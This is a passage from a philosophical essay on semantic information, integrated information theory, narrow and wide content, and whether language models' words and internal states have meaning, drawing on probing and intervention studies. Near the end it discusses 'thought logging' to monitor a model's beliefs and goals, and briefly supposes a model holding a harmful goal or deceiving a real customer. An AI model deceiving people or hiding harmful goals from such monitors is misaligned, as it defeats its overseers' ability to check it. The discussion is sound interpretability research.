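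The value of a sensor also depends on how much food there is. A forager with a completely random sensor still runs into some food by chance. If v is its speed and v\* the speed at which chance finds would exactly replace the fuel it burns, its expected lifetime is the time its starting fuel would last divided by (1 − v/v\*). At half of v\*, it can expect to live twice as long as its starting fuel alone would allow. At v\*, it can expect to live indefinitely, so an accurate sensor would make almost no difference. Doubling the energy that flows into the field halves v\*. Information could therefore matter more to a forager in a poor field than to an identical one moving at the same speed in a rich field.

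### Information that does harm

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also ran their five-site model with an agent that walks away from its stored target. The target was always correct, so whenever the food was at one end, the agent went to the other end and starved. With a scrambled target, it sometimes went the right way by luck. The value of its information was therefore −13.7 bits. It still had 1.37 bits of semantic information, because this measure includes all the bits that affect viability, whether they help or harm.

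They suggest that, on their theory, negative value is how a system can misrepresent the world. This doesn't seem right, because the agent's target is accurate and the agent only uses it wrongly. Similarly, McCarthy's heating system failed because a valve was stuck, although none of his thermostats had a false belief.

Another of their measures comes closer to capturing error. It assigns a number to each pair of states instead of averaging over them all. For the bird whose memory is right four times in five, the number is log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68, when the memory matches the tree, and log₂(0.1/0.25), or −1.32, when it doesn't. The negative number marks a case where the memory was misleading, but misleading information isn't necessarily false. The memory's content is that the seeds are in one tree with probability 0.8 and in the other with probability 0.2. Finding them in the less likely tree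 doesn't refute this, just as a wet day doesn't refute a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of sunshine.

Things other than survival can also go well or badly for an animal. A male redback spider that finds a female is often eaten while mating. If viability means his own survival, information about where she is has negative value, even though his senses evolved to help him find females. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe a related measure, the *fitness value of information*, which concerns population growth. Suppose wet and dry seasons are equally likely and a plant comes in two forms, each of which survives only one kind of season. Without a forecast, the safest strategy is to produce half of each form, so half the plants die every season. With a perfect cue, which carries 1 bit, every plant can survive, and the population doubles once more per season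 than it otherwise would. This measure explains the spider's behaviour better, but it measures what is good for the population, not for the spider.

### Who chooses the viability function

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to measuring information by how well it serves a goal assigned by a scientist, because the information then has meaning for the scientist rather than for the system. Yet they acknowledge that the scientist also chooses the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues, by contrast, describe viability as defined from within the system, and Bartlett and colleagues say it emerges from how an agent and its environment interact. Kolchinsky is an author of all three papers, so this is probably a difference of emphasis, but it matters a great deal to the claim that no outside interpreter is needed.

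Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a partial answer. A viability function can apply to anything, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas goals differ from case to case, and a system nearly always has to exist to achieve any goal. This makes existence a less arbitrary standard than most. But the scientist also has to choose the boundary of the system, the starting conditions and the length of time. The bird's memory of its seeds has a lot of semantic information over a year but almost none over an hour, because a bird with a scrambled memory won't starve that quickly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the options that make the measured values as large as possible. This is systematic, but a large value doesn't guarantee that the options match anything the bird cares about. An outsider no longer has to interpret the bird's states, but still has to decide what counts as the bird doing well.

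### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues think that meaning belongs to conscious experience and doesn't depend on survival. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of his theory. The theory begins with five features that Tononi's group considers undeniable in any experience: it exists for the one who has it, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has a structure. The group then looks for physical systems whose parts affect one another in a way that has the same five features.

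To test for unity, they calculate how much of a system's influence on itself would disappear if the system were cut into parts in the way that does the least damage. A set of units that scores higher than any overlapping set is a *complex*, and only complexes are conscious.

So far, "distinction" has meant any inner difference that separates a system's inputs, but this theory uses the word more narrowly. A *causal distinction* is a group of units whose present state picks out a cause and an effect inside the complex in a way that the group's parts could not separately. Suppose unit A is on, which makes it certain that unit B will be on next. With the connection cut, B would be on half the time. The irreducible effect of A on B is then 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1. If B were certain to be on even with the connection cut, the effect would be zero and there would be no distinction. The same test gives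 a value for the cause, and the distinction's strength is the smaller of the two values.

A *relation* exists when the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap on some units and specify the same state for them. Imagine three units in a row, a, b and c. If a system has distinctions whose effects are on a, on b, on c, and on all three together, there are three relations, one between each single unit and the trio. If it also has distinctions with effects on the pairs ab and bc, there are 17 relations. This larger structure places b between a and c because both pairs include b. The single units and the trio alone don't set b apart from a and c.

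All the distinctions and relations of a complex make up its *cause–effect structure*. Albantakis and colleagues claim that an experience is identical to this structure, so every aspect of what it is like to see a white wall corresponds to some part of the structure. They add up the strengths of all the distinctions and relations to get the amount of consciousness, Φ. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) conclude that "the meaning is the feeling". On this view, what a distant sound or nausea means to you is what it feels like.

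In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) explain how this differs from the information engineers measure. When Alice texts Bob that the house is on fire, an engineer can calculate how many bits the message needs without knowing what it means. They hold that the meaning is in Alice's experience and in Bob's, and that she has communicated it only if the message produces a structure in him that resembles hers. Adding an independent channel to a telephone line increases the information it can carry, but adding an independent unit to a complex doesn't make the complex larger, because cutting the unit off would make no difference to the unit or to the complex.

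### What a stimulus triggers

If meaning is entirely inside the complex, we still need an account of what the senses contribute. Mayner and colleagues answer that a stimulus triggers an inner state without supplying its meaning. They measure how far it does so with the *triggering coefficient*:

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the inner state given the stimulus, and q is the state's overall probability if all possible stimuli are equally likely. If the stimulus doesn't raise the probability of the state, t is zero.

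Suppose there are eight possible stimuli. An inner state occurs half the time after each of two of them and never after the other six. Its overall probability is q = (½ + ½)/8 = 1/8, and its probability after either of the two stimuli is p = 1/2. Then log₂(p/q) = log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂(1/q) = log₂ 8 = 3, so t = 2/3.

The coefficient t is 1 if a stimulus always produces the state, even if other stimuli always produce it too. It therefore measures the extent to which a stimulus caused a state, but doesn't show which stimulus the state is about. In a dream, t is close to zero, but the experience and its meaning can be the same as when you are awake.

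Mayner and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated networks, each with 13 units. A row of eight sensors outside the network feeds into eight of the units. Four other units each detect certain patterns in a group of five sensors, and the last unit turns on if any of those four detects one. In B1, the patterns are short unbroken segments (01110, 01100 and 00110). In B2, they are 01110 and 00100, which have an odd number of active sensors in the centre. If the sensors show 01110, every unit in B1 can be in the same state as the corresponding unit in B2, but the cause–effect structures differ because the pattern detectors would respond differently to other patterns. They say that B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment and B2 interprets it as a centred odd pattern.

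This resembles the equivalence test, which also depends on what a system would do with inputs it hasn't received. The two networks would soon behave differently if the next pattern were 00100, so they don't yet show that cause–effect structure can differ when possible behaviour is the same.

### Matching a structure to an environment

Tononi and his colleagues accept that an animal's experiences are usually related to its surroundings. To measure this relationship, they expose a complex to a sequence of stimuli from an environment and add up the distinctions and relations that the sequence triggers, weighted by their strengths and triggering coefficients. A component that appears more than once counts only once, at its highest value. They do the same with a random sequence of stimuli and subtract the result. The *matching* between the complex and the environment is the average difference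 over the stretch of the sequence where that average is largest. It is high when the environment triggers a richer and more varied set of structures than noise would.

In their simulation, one environment produced mostly segments and another mostly centred odd patterns. They ran 32 trials of four stimuli for each combination of network and environment. B1 matched the segment environment better than B2 did, and B2 matched the other environment better. This is expected because the researchers built each network to detect the patterns that one of the environments produces. The simulation shows that the measure gives sensible results, but not that it captures anything about animals.

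Matching has no effect on what a state means. In one of the environments, a process generates segments three sensors long. In another, a process generates only segments two sensors long, but two of them sometimes overlap and look like a longer one. In a third, everything is noise, and a three-sensor segment occasionally appears by chance. If B1 is in the same state each time, Mayner and colleagues say that its experience has the same meaning in all three environments, though only the first contains anything for the experience to refer to. We can't call the case of the overlapping segments an error under this theory, although it looks like one, because an error would need a content that requires a single long segment to be there, and the theory identifies meaning with a feeling, which isn't true or false.

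### From feeling to content

Some philosophers think that a feeling can fix a content that is true or false. If you seem to see a red ball in front of you, your experience presents the world as containing a red ball, and it seems to do so just because of what it is like. Content that comes from the character of experience in this way is *phenomenal intentionality*. Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) and Brian Loar have used it to argue for narrow content:

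1. Internal duplicates have experiences that feel the same.
2. What an experience feels like determines at least part of what it represents.
3. So internal duplicates share at least part of what their experiences represent.

For example, if a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat is a duplicate of yours, it seems hard to deny that it too is having an experience as of a red ball, and that the experience is mistaken.

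Fred Dretske and Michael Tye reject the first premise. They think that what an experience feels like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on things outside the head. For Dretske, these include the functions that the senses acquired through evolution. Two duplicates with different histories could then feel different things. Dretske accepted that Swampman, who has no history, would have no experiences at all. That is hard to accept, because Swampman would wince, complain and ask for painkillers for the same immediate physical reasons as Davidson would. Other philosophers reject the premise because they think seeing a ball involves the ball itself, so seeing one and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience even if you can't tell them apart.

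Ned Block's story of Inverted Earth (1990) challenges the second premise. Everything on this planet has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth, and the people's colour words are swapped too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Someone secretly moves you there and puts lenses in your eyes that swap the colours back, so the sky looks the same as it did on Earth and you call it "blue" like everyone else. Block argues that after many years among them, the content of your word "blue" and of the visual state that goes with it will change to yellow, although the sky will still feel the same to you.

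A defender can reply that only the wide content has changed and that the feeling still fixes a narrow content, but they then have to say what that narrow content is. It can't be that the sky is blue or that it is yellow, because either would make the experience wrong on one of the planets. "The sky has the colour that normally causes this experience" is true on both, but it brings in the surroundings again, as Chalmers's proposal did for Mirror Man. The argument is more convincing for shapes and positions than for colours, since it is harder to imagine a world where an experience of something round normally and correctly represents squares. It is less convincing for thoughts than for colours, because Putnam's thoughts about elms and beeches needn't feel any different, apart from the words.

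Integrated information theory appears to support both premises, because it identifies an experience with a structure inside the complex. But Albantakis and colleagues deny that experiences must be about anything, because people can reach states without reference to an object through meditation or drugs. If they are right, a cause–effect structure isn't enough for content that could be true or false. The theory would need to explain which structures have such content and why, and the slogan that the meaning is the feeling doesn't explain this.

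### The standing of the theory

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi credit the theory with strong explanatory and predictive power, but in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer statement of the charge in 2025, along with a reply from the theory's defenders. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. If meaning is cause–effect structure, the grid's states would also be rich in meaning, even if they didn't help it recognise or do anything.

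The most careful test so far compared the theory with global neuronal workspace theory, according to which we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before anyone collected the data. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The team showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some patients, electrodes in the brain.

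As Tononi's theory predicted, some activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the picture was visible. But the theory also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised throughout that time, and the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory did no better overall. It predicted a new burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture disappeared, but this burst was mostly missing.

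A theory doesn't deserve to be called pseudoscience for getting some of its predictions wrong. But these predictions were about where and when brain activity occurs, and the test didn't measure a cause–effect structure. Mayner and colleagues could only sample the structure of the 13-unit network B1 with every unit off, because calculating all of it was not feasible, and the sample alone contained 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. The claim that such a structure is the meaning of an experience is therefore a long way from being tested.

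### One bird in two forests

We can compare the measures by imagining two birds that are exactly alike inside but live in different forests. Each is in a memory state, L, that makes it fly to the left-hand tree, and has another possible state that would make it fly to the right-hand one. In the first forest, the seeds are always where the bird hid them, but in the second, a squirrel always moves them to the other tree.

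| | First forest | Squirrel's forest |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bird in state L flies | left | left |
| Where the seeds are | left | right |
| Amount of semantic information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Value of the information | positive | negative |
| Semantic content of L | seeds on the left | seeds on the right |
| Cause–effect structure | the same in both | the same in both |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives L different content in the two birds, much as "water" has different content on Earth and Twin Earth, so their theory is a form of externalism. It also gives an odd result in the squirrel's forest, where the bird flies left and goes hungry even though its memory has the true content that the seeds are on the right. On a theory based on selected function, L would more plausibly mean that the seeds are on the left, which the squirrel has made false.

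According to integrated information theory, L has the same meaning in both forests, if it has any. The equivalence test gives the same result, because the birds would respond the same way to any series of inputs. But integrated information theory isn't strictly internalist either. A complex has to score higher on unity than every other set of units that overlaps it. If somebody wired one bird's brain into a larger network that scored higher, the brain would no longer be a complex, and its states would lose their own meaning even if nothing inside it had changed. Neither forest connects a bird's brain to such a network, so this exception doesn't affect the table.

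Albantakis and colleagues stress that cause–effect structure can also differ between systems that behave identically. For example, two devices might both beep whenever a flash of light has the same colour as the one before. One passes each colour along a one-way chain of units and compares the latest two. The other uses units that act back on one another. The chain as a whole has no integrated information, because its later units never affect its earlier ones, but the other device may have some. By the equivalence test, the corresponding states of the two devices have the same meaning. If the devices helped their owners survive equally well, their semantic information could also be the same.

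In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection they called the unfolding argument. Over any limited period, a one-way network can reproduce the behaviour of a network with loops, including everything a person would say about their own experience. An experiment that relies on what people say or do therefore couldn't show that the loops matter. Defenders reply that each of us knows from our own case that we are conscious, and that we can study which features of our own brains accompany consciousness before extending the theory to other systems. This is a fair reply if we can show in some other way that the loops in our brains matter, but the evidence will still consist largely of reports.

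Cause–effect structure separates the two devices, which might appeal to a defender of functional consequence who counts a state's effects on other inner states. It would also separate the pupil who calculates from the pupil who recalls an enormous table, if their brains had different structures. But it leaves out everything a state does beyond the complex. Suppose a surgeon crossed the nerves between the bird's brain and its wings, outside the complex, so that L sent the bird to the right-hand tree. In the squirrel's forest, the bird would now find its seeds every time, and the value of its information would change from negative to positive. On Tononi's theory, its memory would still feel and mean exactly what it did before.

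## Role and reference in language models

The bird in each forest had hidden some seeds, but a language model trained only on text has never encountered a seed or a tree. It can still produce a sensible paragraph about how birds find food. Critics think its words are meaningless, while people who explain meaning by functional consequence may think the model has most of what meaning requires.

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a *vector*, and transforms these vectors in a series of layers. In *pre-training*, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers usually then train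 the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores guide further adjustments to the first network.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells the thought experiment they used. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. When A mentions coconuts, the octopus replies much as B would have, but it has no way of connecting the signal with coconuts.

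Bender and Koller also predicted that if A reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus won't be able to help. This prediction hasn't held up for language models. Current chatbots, which have learned from far more text than two castaways could exchange, give usable advice about bears. But the argument about reference doesn't depend on the prediction. The octopus is in the same position as the wheeled device, which worked the same way with a light sensor or a temperature sensor.

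Text-only models are also less typical than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for systems that may also process images, computer code and commands to other software. Photographs of coconuts give a model a more direct causal link to coconuts than the octopus had. But a photograph, like text, enters the network as vectors, and an internalist can't appeal to what produced them.

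### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without argument, that reference is the key to meaning. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one, and we can think about an aphid-sized accordion. We also know what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could be one. A country might make its stamps from clear glass or keep track of them entirely online, and they would still be stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill therefore explain meaning by conceptual role. They conclude that we can find out whether a model means anything only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its design or training data.

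Some of these relations are easy to measure. In an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the vectors for colour words from three text-trained models and compared them with a standard three-dimensional map that places similar-looking colours close together. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. The match was modest but statistically significant.

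Piantadosi and Hill explain why text might contain so much structure. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer those concepts from the writing, much as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Similarly, mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a multidimensional system from a record of just one dimension. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data included no zinc ions.

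These are good reasons to expect a model to recover many of the relations between our concepts, but weaker reasons to think that reference is unimportant. "Aphid-sized accordion" has no referent, but we understand it because we know what aphids and accordions are. The example doesn't show that a whole language could have meaning if none of its words referred to anything. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a finding that large models can match their own structure to a real domain after a few examples that connect words with things. Those examples supply information that the structure alone lacked, as Newman's objection would lead us to expect.

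Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role, which matters for some words but not others. The role of a word like "coconut" includes reference, so it is long-armed in Harman's sense, and the theory is a form of externalism for such words.

### The rules for "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only when the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and will naturally think she means the equipment. But she meant the animal, so most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant, even though another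 interpretation was more obvious.

Internalists might hope that logical words, at least, need no such help, since a person's inferences left only one interpretation for "and" if they never led from truth to falsehood. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a model may follow the rules for "and", but deny that this tells us what the rules apply to. An electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, and its inputs needn't be beliefs or sentences. Even if we insist on reading its voltages as truth values, there are two ways to do it:

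| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false and false gives false | true or true gives true |
| low, high | low | false and true gives false | true or false gives true |
| high, low | low | true and false gives false | false or true gives true |
| high, high | high | true and true gives true | false or false gives false |

The same gate computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second. Nothing inside it favours either.

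A language model's behavior gives us more evidence about meaning than a logic gate's does. If it outputs "P and Q" and later relies on P in a calculation, "and" is a better translation than "or". But this assumes that outputting a sentence counts as asserting it, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny.

Their case against intentions in models is less convincing. The intention they require can be implicit, with no conscious thought about meaning. Sita has it if her concept of the animal, rather than the sports equipment, leads her to say "bat". They argue that a model can't meet this condition because it has the same vector for "bat" whichever meaning is relevant. That is true when the token enters the network, but in later layers the vector also depends on the surrounding words. The states that lead a model to output "bat" after a passage about caves also differ from those that would lead it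 to do so after a passage about baseball. The model could therefore have different inner states for the two senses, and those states could explain its choice of word. We would still have to show that one of them is about animals, so the argument again depends on the content of internal states.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. But developers can turn the randomness off, and it would be strange if changing that setting gave the model's words meaning.

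Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. We can read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they call the result *ersatz meaning*. But an ant would produce a sentence only by luck, whereas a model produces sentences reliably because people wrote its training text. A photocopy might be a better comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what she wrote. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that a model's outputs derive their meaning in a similar way, since training makes the model sensitive to whether people can understand its output.

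Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case of internal duplicates, in which a community writes exactly the sentences English speakers write but means something very different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that the model is sensitive to the statistics of the text and not to whether anyone can understand it.

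In Putnam's Twin Earth example, only the reference of "water" has to differ between the two planets. In 1750 the people on Twin Earth would have written the same sentences about "water" as people here, so two models trained on the two planets' books could be exact duplicates. But Oscar and his twin are duplicates too, and Putnam didn't conclude that their words were meaningless. The duplicate models are therefore better evidence against an internalist account of reference than against the idea that models' words have meaning.

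### Borrowed reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave an externalist defence of language models in 2024. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their main example, a student who has never heard of Giuseppe Peano reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she tells her teacher. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so the only thing she believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Yet we would say she has made a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. The name she uses refers to Peano because she got it from people who used it for him.

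Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can acquire reference in this way too. The shapes in its training text have a history of meaningful use, so they are more than bare shapes. On this view, the octopus could refer to coconuts if tapping the cable was enough to make it part of the community.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that exposure to a name is enough to refer with it, and they cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name then refers to the aardvark, because the owner doesn't intend to use it as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention to use a name as others do must be very undemanding, since many speakers couldn't describe it. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none against it either.

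Burge's patient gave some evidence that he intended to follow his community's usage when he accepted his doctor's correction and gave up his belief that he had arthritis in his thigh. Chatbots often accept corrections too, but this is weaker evidence of such an intention, because developers train them on what people prefer and they sometimes accept mistaken corrections. It also isn't obvious which part of a chatbot would have the intention.

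If the defence works, it gives "Peano" and "coconut" the right referents, but it doesn't help explain what a model does, because the two models trained on different planets would refer to different liquids and still produce the same text. The encyclopedia that Dennett and Haugeland imagined loading into a computer also contains words that refer to Peano, but on the usual view their intentionality is derived. Deciding whether a model's internal states have content of their own requires a different argument.

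### Content fixed in unfamiliar ways

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider a bank program that gives an applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550 and rejects her mortgage application. She asks what makes the number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't answer her question, and the same network could have learned to judge political affiliation if the bank had trained it on different data. Cappelen and Dever compare this to studying a banknote's molecules to find out why it has value. We need to look instead at things outside the network, such as the human credit assessments it learned to match.

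They also think that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely. A program has no ancestors that escaped from snakes, and it may not have intentions. They propose, among other things, that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this proposal, if most of a model's information about the name "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. As with "bat", the model's later states could distinguish the two men, but the proposal would then have to apply to those states rather than to a single vector for the name.

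In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest that an AI system's words could get their content in an unfamiliar way. They argue that externalism is true of English partly because English speakers defer to experts and care where a name came from. Creatures who behaved differently could have words that get their meaning in some other way. For example, they suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied training text, extracts and stores pages. The contents could be unfamiliar too. A system that looks for why people in some community are dying younger might identify a factor that no human word describes.

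This seems to allow almost anything to have content. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock says it is snowing, because the positions of its quartz crystals are how rocks get their meanings. They answer that content should help us explain and assess what a system does, and the crystals don't contribute to any such explanation. This is a sensible test, but their own suggestion about Common Crawl hasn't passed it, because they don't identify anything GPT-3 does that we would understand better if the meanings of its words depended on how an archive stores web pages.

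### What training selects for

In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named the underlying difficulty the *vector grounding problem*. A language model turns vectors into other vectors, so it is unclear how any of them could be about coconuts. Drawing on teleosemantics, they propose that an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and some process has selected it for doing so. Text could provide the information indirectly, because what people write about coconuts depends partly on coconuts. Training could provide the selection, since it keeps the weights that work and changes the others. Williams sees a significant difficulty with the indirect link, because people often write about things that are absent, false or imaginary.

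Selection also has to favour the right task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard the news. A model with no further training still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is right if the model's task is to predict what people would write next, but wrong if its task is to name the capital.

According to Williams, pre-training selects only for the first task, because it makes a likely continuation more probable even if it is false. In training on human feedback, however, people who compare answers may reject one because it is false. Truth then helps explain the model's dispositions, so this training can select for the second task.

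Human feedback doesn't always select for truth. A rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw". The truth of an answer affects the model only by affecting what raters believe, and so what they approve. This chain resembles the one from speck to snap to food in the frog, and we can ask again which link determines the meaning. Truth has more influence when raters look up each answer. When the feedback comes from software that runs a program the model has written, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether the program works.

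Williams applies selection to *structural correspondences*, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances between towns. Such matches are easy to find. The neurons in your brain might differ in colour, and the pattern of colours might match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours. Williams therefore sets two conditions for a correspondence to give a state its content. Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

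The second condition is hard to test because the relations among words often resemble the relations among things. If a model's states match the relations between countries and capitals, the match may be a side effect of how often their names occur together. Williams suggests using cases where the two patterns differ. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but writers may mention Australia and Sydney together more often. Researchers could adjust a network so that its states matched one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improved its performance more. Performance would mean predicting text for a model with only pre-training, and giving true answers for a model also trained with suitable human feedback.

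### Changing a model's states

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read some fact from a network's internal states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects this method with theories that explain a state's content by the information it carries, and connects interventions with theories that explain content by how the system uses the state.

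Williams describes two interventions on geographical knowledge. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when some models answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers copied this vector and added it while the models processed other countries. It turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The method failed less often for some other relations, such as changing a verb into the past tense.

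In 2023 Chen and colleagues used probes to find the directions in two models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the state for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the state towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that neither model had received human feedback, so the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text. The researchers also did not test whether changing the pattern of word associations would have had a larger effect.

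In another well-known intervention, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a single fact in a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers points out that such changes are fragile. When the prompt said that Rome had a tower and left the name for the model to fill in, the altered model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who believed that the tower was in Rome could have named the tower given the city, as well as the city given the tower, so the researchers had probably changed something narrower than a belief.

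In the most influential experiment of this kind, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players turn over each other's discs on a board with 64 squares. The network received only the names of the squares, one after another, without the rules. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers could use probes to read from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent.

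The researchers then altered the network's internal state as if a disc had changed colour, and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it predicted, the network made an average of 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for positions that can't arise in a real game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, a result that memorised games couldn't explain.

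Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to read the same states. The original probes, which classified discs as black or white, had to be fairly complicated. Much simpler probes worked when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so the legal moves depend on this distinction. Here the consequences of a state helped researchers choose between two descriptions of its content.

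Keyon Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to develop a stricter test in 2024. A network that has learned the game should accept the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same position with the same player to move. It should accept different continuations after lists that lead to positions with different legal continuations. A network trained on computer-generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, although most of the single moves it predicted were legal. Networks trained on taxi routes in New York also made good predictions without making the right distinctions. They gave valid directions nearly every time, but their success rate fell to about 67 per cent when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets.

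In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They found features that they associated with Texas in the computation leading from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed these and activated features associated with California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Features for Georgia led to Atlanta, and features for the Byzantine Empire led to Constantinople, although places outside the United States sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

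The team identified the features with a second network trained to imitate the first, and a different imitation might have divided the activity differently. The researchers also said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, the results for Texas and Othello support Piantadosi and Hill better than similarities between vectors do. An octopus that had only memorised which signal follows which would have no internal state between "Dallas" and "Austin" that anyone could swap for another. The model has such a state, and it affects the answer much as a person's belief that Dallas is in Texas would affect theirs.

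But the experiments can't show that this state refers to Texas. If people on another planet wrote the same books as we do but used "Texas" and "Austin" to name other places, a duplicate model trained there would also give "Sacramento" after the same intervention. The experiment would therefore have the same result whichever place the word referred to.

This matters less for Othello. The computer-generated games involved no physical discs, and the same lists of moves could describe a game played with coloured lamps. The network's states would match the lamps just as well, but an Othello player wouldn't think anything was missing, because the game is the same with lamps or discs. Texas, by contrast, is more than the relations between the word "Texas" and other words.

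### Reading a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants to read whole attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, from a model's internal states, not just single concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the model has that goal or only believes that somebody else does. He proposes *thought logging*, in which another system would continually record what a model believes, wants and supposes. During a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning and an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would achieve it.

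Externalism is an obstacle to this project. If content depends on surroundings or history, somebody who knew every weight and internal state of a model still couldn't write its log. Chalmers considers three ways around the problem. The log could also take in facts about the model's environment, but we may not know which facts are relevant. It could record only narrow content, which he thinks is enough for many purposes. Or it could use descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

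Such a description still depends somewhat on the environment, but this seldom matters in practice. The people who read the log live on the same planet as the people who wrote the model's training text, so they will usually understand the log's words correctly.

Narrow content may even be an advantage when developers test a model with simulated customers. If the simulation is good enough, the model will go through the same internal states as it would with real customers, so a narrow log would be the same in both cases. That would help the developers predict what the model will do after its release. But they couldn't learn from the log whether the model had deceived a real person, because that depends on who the model was talking to.

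## Networks without uniquely defined inner parts

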